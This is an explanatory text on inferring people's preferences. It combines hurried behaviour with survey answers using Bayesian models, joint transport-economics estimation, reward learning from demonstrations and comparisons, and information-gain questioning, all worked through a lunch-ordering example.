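### Choosing the form of the question

Different forms of question suit different gaps in the evidence.

| Form | Example | What the answer provides | Main weakness |
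|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How much would you like B, from 0 to 10? | A quick view of many options | People use the scale differently |
| Comparison | Would you rather have A or B? | The direction of a preference | Says little about its strength |
| Trade-off | Would you take A now, or wait four minutes for B? | Strength, in minutes or money | Sensitive to the first amount mentioned |
| Free text | What should an assistant know before ordering for you? | Considerations the observer had not thought of | Leaves out what seems obvious |
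| Reasons | Why did you order A today? | Clues about habit, haste or false beliefs | People may invent a reason afterwards |

Ratings are most useful for comparing one person's options with each other. If one worker gives B a 7 and another gives it a 5, the second may like it just as much but use high numbers less often. Asking people to compare options directly avoids this problem, though the observer should vary which option comes first in case the order affects the answer.

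Trade-off questions give the most information about how strong a preference is. If the worker would wait two minutes for B but not six, B is worth between two and six minutes of waiting, and a question about four minutes would halve that range. The observer should sometimes start from a low amount and sometimes from a high one, to see whether the starting point affects the result. Trade-off questions can also correct conclusions drawn from general statements. *What Do People Want?* used more than a million choices to compare 126 aspects of well-being. Its results suggest that theories of well-being may give too much weight to abstract aims such as happiness and life satisfaction, and too little to concrete ones such as family.

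But asking indirectly does not make an answer more honest. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring what people would pay from their choices between products overstated the amount by more than asking them directly did.

Free text works best at the start, when the observer does not yet know what matters. It should not be the only source, because people rarely mention what they take for granted. Ellis and Huang, for example, imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The observer could turn each consideration in the text into a comparison or a trade-off and check whether the answers agree. The reasons people give also need checking. If the worker says they ordered A because it was listed first, the observer can move A down the menu and see whether they still order it.

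A question asked during the worker's two-minute lunch break will get a rushed answer, whatever its form. It is better to ask at a quiet time, with both menus in view, no time limit and, as in the tests for haste, no enforced wait. It also helps if an answer might have consequences, so the observer could tell the worker that one of their answers, drawn at random, will decide tomorrow's lunch. When no answer can have consequences, the observer can ask how certain the worker is and give less weight to doubtful answers. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* found that this correction reduces overstatement.

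Finally, the observer should repeat some questions after a few weeks. If 30 percent of answers are random, as in the survey about lives, a single answer matches the person's real preference about 85 percent of the time. Two answers that agree match it about 97 percent of the time, provided that the random answers are independent and the person doesn't just remember the first one. Repetition can't expose an error that the person makes every time, such as always giving the respectable answer, so the observer should also change the wording and order of repeated questions and ask about some preferences in a different form.

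## Combining observed behaviour with questions

The office worker ordered meal A three times in a hurry, then answered "B" when asked at a quiet moment. An observer usually does better to use both the orders and the answer, weighting each by the errors it is likely to contain, because relying on only one discards evidence. The orders are informative because they had consequences, and the answer is informative because the worker wasn't rushed.

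### One preference, separate errors

The orders and the answer come from the same preference, but through different processes. The observer models the errors of each process separately, works out how probable the evidence is under each possible preference, and multiplies:

P(preference | all the evidence) ∝ P(preference) × P(orders | preference) × P(answer | preference)

Suppose people have two minutes to choose. They order A with probability 0.7 if they prefer it, and with probability 0.55 if they prefer B, because A is at the top of the list. The probability of three orders of A is then 0.7³ = 0.343 if the worker prefers A and 0.55³ = 0.166 if the worker prefers B. If we start from even odds and then see three orders of A, the probability that the worker prefers A is 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.166), or 67 percent.

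Suppose also that, without time pressure, 80 percent of people who prefer B answer "B", and so do 30 percent of people who prefer A, perhaps because B sounds healthier. The worker answers "B", so we multiply the two figures by 0.3 and 0.8, which gives 0.103 and 0.133. The probability that the worker prefers A falls to 44 percent.

The result depends heavily on how the observer models haste.

| Assumed effect of haste | Chance of ordering A if the worker prefers A, or B | Prefers A, after three orders | Prefers A, after the answer "B" |
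|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and a pull towards the first meal | 0.7, 0.55 | 67% | 44% |
| Noise only | 0.7, 0.3 | 93% | 83% |
| None | 0.9, 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

An observer who ignores haste would need seven separate answers of "B" before concluding that the worker probably prefers B. These probabilities are invented, but the observer could estimate real ones by testing the worker with and without time pressure. The observer can include other evidence, such as response times, in the product in the same way.

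### When multiplying counts evidence twice

Multiplying is correct only if, for a given preference, an error in one piece of evidence does not make an error in another more likely. The three lunches may not meet this condition. If the worker chose on the first day and then repeated the order out of habit, the three orders provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability that the worker prefers A is 56 percent before the answer and 32 percent after it.

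Behaviour and answers can also share a bias. Suppose half of people choose the first option on a menu or questionnaire, and the other half choose their preferred meal 90 percent of the time. Meal A is listed first in both, and this time the worker orders A and also answers "A".

Each piece of evidence on its own has probability 0.95 if the worker prefers A and 0.55 if the worker prefers B, which makes a preference for A 63 percent likely. Treating the two as independent and multiplying their probabilities raises this to 75 percent. But someone who takes the first item will do so both times, so the correct probabilities for the pair are 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.905 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.505. These make a preference for A 64 percent likely, so the answer adds only about one percentage point.

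With ten such choices of A, multiplying gives a 99.6 percent probability that the worker prefers A. The correct figure drops to 57 percent, because always choosing the first item suggests that the worker isn't reading the list. A questionnaire that listed B first would be far more useful. If the worker still answered "A", the probability that they prefer A would be 99 percent.

Transport researchers face a similar problem when they build survey questions around a trip the person made. According to *Estimation on stated-preference experiments constructed from revealed-preference choices* (2008), this makes the questions more realistic but breaks the independence that standard methods assume. For example, a passenger may take a slow bus because it stops outside their door, which the researcher doesn't know. If the researcher asks whether the passenger would still take the bus if it were ten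 minutes slower, the convenient stop affects both the trip and the answer.

### Joint estimation in transport economics

Economists who study travel have combined the two kinds of data for decades. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, proposed a method that allows explicitly for bias and random error in what people say. It assumes that people trade off features such as time and cost in the same way in real trips and in surveys. Each source also has terms of its own, which can absorb a bias in the survey, and its own level of noise:

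P(survey answer) ∝ e^(μ × (value from the shared trade-offs + survey terms))

The model for real trips has the same form, with μ fixed at 1. So μ is the survey's beta divided by the beta for real trips, and a value below 1 means the answers are noisier than the trips. The researcher looks for the trade-offs, extra terms and μ that make all the trips and answers together most probable.

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied this to a route where four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages. The operator wanted to know how many people would switch from buses and cars if 13 trains had them. The researchers could not estimate this from real trips alone, so they also asked travellers to rank rail, bus and car under imagined improvements.

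For business travellers, the real trips implied that an hour was worth about 1,500 yen, the survey implied 400, and the joint model gave 560. The joint model predicted that the extra trains would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5 to 77.4 percent. Its near-exact match to the existing shares is no evidence for the forecast, because the method sets the constants for real trips to match those shares.

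### Reward-rational choice

Machine-learning researchers have extended the idea beyond trips and surveys. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a Boltzmann choice. To interpret an action in this way, the robot needs two things:

- The options the person was choosing among, which are often implicit.
- A rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, so that the reward function can score it.

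Suppose a person switches off a robot when they could have done nothing. Switching it off makes it stand still from then on, while doing nothing would have let it finish what it was doing. The robot can infer that the person preferred it to stand still. Even shoes lined up neatly by a door are evidence of a preference, since somebody made the effort to put them that way.

If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function, their probabilities multiply, and each piece i has its own rationality parameter βᵢ:

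P(all the evidence | reward) = the product over i of [e^(βᵢ × reward of the chosen option) ÷ the sum of the same term over all the options]

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit set of options is risky, because the robot may assume the wrong set. For example, if a lunch assistant puts A in the basket and the worker doesn't cancel it, the worker has chosen between A and no lunch, so the choice provides no evidence about B. Here the formula also needs an extra term for the worker's tendency to stick with the first meal.

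### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

A demonstration contains some information about every part of a task, but it is imprecise, especially when the task is hard to perform. A comparison between two options is easier to get right but provides at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations to set the initial probabilities of different reward functions and then refines them with comparisons, with a separate beta for each source.

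Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They usually set beta to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so a demonstration counts for much less per unit of reward. They proved that, if the person follows the Boltzmann rule, collecting demonstrations before asking comparison questions yields at least as much information as doing it the other way round. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one.

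In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations did not always help. For a robot arm that is hard to steer, three demonstrations worked worse than one but better than none. Poor demonstrations made the robot give more weight to the wrong reward functions, and the comparisons then had to correct this.

Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations alone or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They then watched it work in a new setting, and most thought the second method had taught it better. The arm trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for its goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. But users didn't find the second method easier, and some complained that the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each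 comparison.

### Choosing the next question

An observer who can ask only a few questions should ask the ones that are likely to reveal most. The usual measure is expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the preference were known

Uncertainty here means entropy. For an answer with probability p, the entropy is −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

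After the worker has ordered A three times, a preference for A is 67 percent likely. The observer is considering asking "A or B?" when the worker is not in a hurry.

1. The chance that the worker answers "B" is 0.67 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.46, so the uncertainty about the answer is 0.996 bits.
2. If the worker prefers A, the chance of "B" is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.881 bits. If the worker prefers B, the chance is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.722 bits. The average, weighted by the two preferences, is 0.829 bits.
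3. The expected gain is 0.996 − 0.829 = 0.167 bits.

Watching one more hurried lunch has an expected gain of 0.015 bits, so the question's expected gain is about eleven times as large. This gain is an average, and a particular answer may leave the observer less certain. Here the answer "B" makes the observer less certain because it moves the probability from 67 percent to 44 percent, which is closer to even.

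The second term in the formula penalises questions that the person would struggle to answer. Bıyık and colleagues show that an earlier method without this term gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. In their user studies, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

Selecting questions by information gain can still produce the wrong questions if the demonstrations were careless. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on avoiding a laptop and forget about the distance to a person. A standard method will treat this as evidence that the distance doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, first identify which features the demonstrator neglected. The robot then discards what it inferred about those features and asks about them, while keeping what it learned about the other relevant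 features. It can also tell the demonstrator which feature it is unsure about.

In simulations, the robot's behaviour scored 13.0 percent higher than with the standard method after five questions, and 30.8 percent higher in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the better-aimed questions and the explanations each helped, and helped more together. But the researchers told participants the robot's goals and specified the neglected feature for the method. The study therefore shows that people can convey a known goal more efficiently, but not how well the method would find a preference that nobody had written down.

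In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked early and then declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. For example, an assistant that asks the worker to think only about nuts can learn how the worker feels about nuts, but not how much the worker would give up to avoid them.

Sometimes it is better to change the situation than to ask a question. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the observer chooses the conditions in which to watch a demonstrator. The method first tries each available condition, then picks those that would reveal most about what is still unknown. In tests with 100 mazes, a version that skipped the first stage learned as much from 20 demonstrations as an observer who cycled through the mazes learned from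 100. Choosing brought no advantage when all the conditions revealed the same information.

The method often chose mazes in which the goals were unreachable. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally attractive. For the lunch worker, a day when A has sold out might be similarly useful, since it shows how B compares with C. But the demonstrators were simulated and followed a near-optimal rule that the observer knew. Villin and colleagues show that an error in the observer's assumed rule adds error to the result, so the method would need a model of how haste affects choices before anyone used it on hurried people.

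### Language models as interviewers

A language model can ask questions in ordinary conversation, but current models rarely do so unprompted. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested seven models on requests whose intent was vague, and none asked a question more than 9 percent of the time. A single instruction encouraging questions raised the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 1.6 to 38.4 percent, but gave the model no way to learn which questions were worth asking.

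Asking bad questions can be worse than asking none. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29 percent of models' attempts to find out what users wanted led to responses that suited those users less well than generic ones.

Long interviews may not help either. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their answers.

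| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| The full interview, with follow-up questions | 40.0% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three points from the interview. Follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than four fixed ones. An audit by a language model found that for 85 percent of the wrong predictions, the transcript contained nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The transcripts did help the model guess people's personality types.

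Because the interviews covered ten broad areas of psychology, the result is stronger evidence against inferring particular decisions from a general description of a person than against asking about the decision itself. Su and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two-hour interviews by an AI system did help predict people's survey answers.

Bose and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, finding out what kind of explanation a user wants. Their method first learns from many complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, such as wanting detail and wanting worked examples. It then asks up to five questions, chosen in one version by information gain, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. The final responses were 80.8 percent aligned with users' preferences, compared with 68.5 percent for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning.

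These users were simulated and reported their preferences accurately, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works for people who are hurried or unsure. Because the method relies on patterns in a population, it could also make mistakes about unusual people, especially on topics it never asks them about.

### Assistance games

In most of these methods, the person behaves or answers questions, and the observer draws conclusions. An assistance game instead models a person and a machine acting together. Both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences, and both know that the machine is learning them.

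This gives the person a reason to teach. A worker who knows that the assistant learns from every order might make the effort to find B on a busy day, so that the assistant doesn't learn a habit. If the assistant takes this into account, it can treat the order as strong evidence. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 might then be about right, even for a hurried order. But they would badly mislead the assistant if the worker had forgotten that it was learning.

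The machine can also learn from what the person chose not to do. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot is told "Do not go into the water." Standing still would literally satisfy the instruction, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a person who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks correction would not have been enough.

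The assistant can also do better by letting the worker intervene. Suppose the preferred meal is worth 1 to the worker and the other 0, and the assistant assigns probability 0.56 to B being the preferred meal. Ordering B immediately is worth 0.56 on average. The assistant could instead propose B and switch to A if the worker objects. If the worker would object 60 percent of the time when they prefer A and 10 percent of the time when they prefer B, proposing B is worth 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.6 ≈ 0.77 on average.

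The benefit depends on how carefully the worker considers the proposal. A worker too busy to read it will never object, and the proposal's value falls back to 0.56. If the worker objects at random half the time, the value falls to 0.5, and the assistant would do better to order without asking. The assistant should therefore make its proposals when the worker has time to consider them.

An assistant that ignores haste has a more serious problem, because it is 99.6 percent sure that the worker prefers A and so has almost no reason to check. An assistance game does not protect against a bad model of the person. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with such a model may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

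### When to stop asking

Questions take time, so an observer needs a rule for when to stop asking them. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stop when the result is negative for every question. This rule requires someone to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring people's values from a few survey answers, stops when the best remaining question's expected information falls below a set fraction of the first question's, so some people answer more questions than others.

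It may be simpler for an assistant to calculate how much a question would improve its decisions. After the three orders of A, the assistant would order A and be right 67.3 percent of the time. Asking first and following the answer would raise that to 73.3 percent. If the worker would wait four minutes to get the meal they prefer, the question is worth 0.06 × 4 minutes, or about 14 seconds, per lunch. A question that takes half a minute to answer is therefore worth asking only if the assistant will use the answer for three or more lunches.

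A question has no value for the decision if the assistant would order the same meal whatever the answer. This can happen because the evidence is already strong, or because the assistant is overconfident. Before it stops asking, the assistant should check whether a more cautious model of how haste affects choices would make another question worthwhile.

### When the sources disagree

Orders and answers may disagree only because of noise, which the separate error models allow for. They may also disagree because the orders show a momentary preference and the answers show a reflective one. In that case, an average would describe neither preference, so the observer should report both.

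The observer can test whether the sources share the same trade-offs by comparing a joint model with two separate ones. In the rail study, the separate models had log-likelihoods (the logarithm of the probability they gave to the data) of −149.25 for real trips and −271.18 for the survey. These total −420.43, which is 7.16 better than the joint model's −427.59. The joint model has three fewer free parameters, so if the trade-offs were the same, twice this difference would exceed 7.8 only about 5 percent of the time. It was 14.3. The travellers' trips and answers therefore probably implied different trade-offs, and the joint value of 560 yen an hour may be a compromise between them. The test overstates the conflict somewhat because it treats several answers from the same person as independent.

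If behaviour and survey answers conflict on only part of the model, the observer can let that part differ between them and share the rest. Morikawa and colleagues did this with the constant for rail, which measures its general appeal apart from speed and cost. When they fitted the two sources separately, the constant was 1.66 for real trips and 0.71 for the survey. The gap may reflect a bias in the answers, or it may have arisen because they used survey answers only from bus and car passengers. They used the constants from real trips for their forecasts, which makes sense for predicting behaviour. An assistant meant to help someone break a habit might have reason to use the survey constants instead.

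### Testing the result

The observer should keep some unhurried choices out of the analysis and use them to test the model. Choices made under the same pressure as the original data are a poor test because a model with the wrong preference can predict them well, as with the smoker.

Suppose the worker has plenty of time and a rearranged menu on ten more days, and orders B on seven of them. Assume that people with time order B as often as they answer "B" in the example, which is 80 percent of the time if they prefer B and 30 percent if they prefer A. This record is then about 540 times as probable under the model that allowed for haste as under the model that used 0.9 and 0.1 for every order.

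Slow choices can't show whether the worker would endorse what the observer has inferred. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to ask. Participants make 20 choices, and after each one they see what a model has inferred, in a sentence such as "You value Tradition Adherence." They can accept, adjust or remove the inference. At the end, they compare two models' summaries of their preferences, shown in random positions, and rate each model's predictions for choices where the two disagree.

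People may accept an inference because it is already on the screen, or because it is flattering. An observer could check for this by sometimes showing people a summary of somebody else's preferences. If they accept those summaries almost as often as their own, their agreement is weak evidence that the inference is right. It also helps to ask again after the assistant has acted on the inference for a few weeks, because the worker will have eaten the lunches and can judge from experience.
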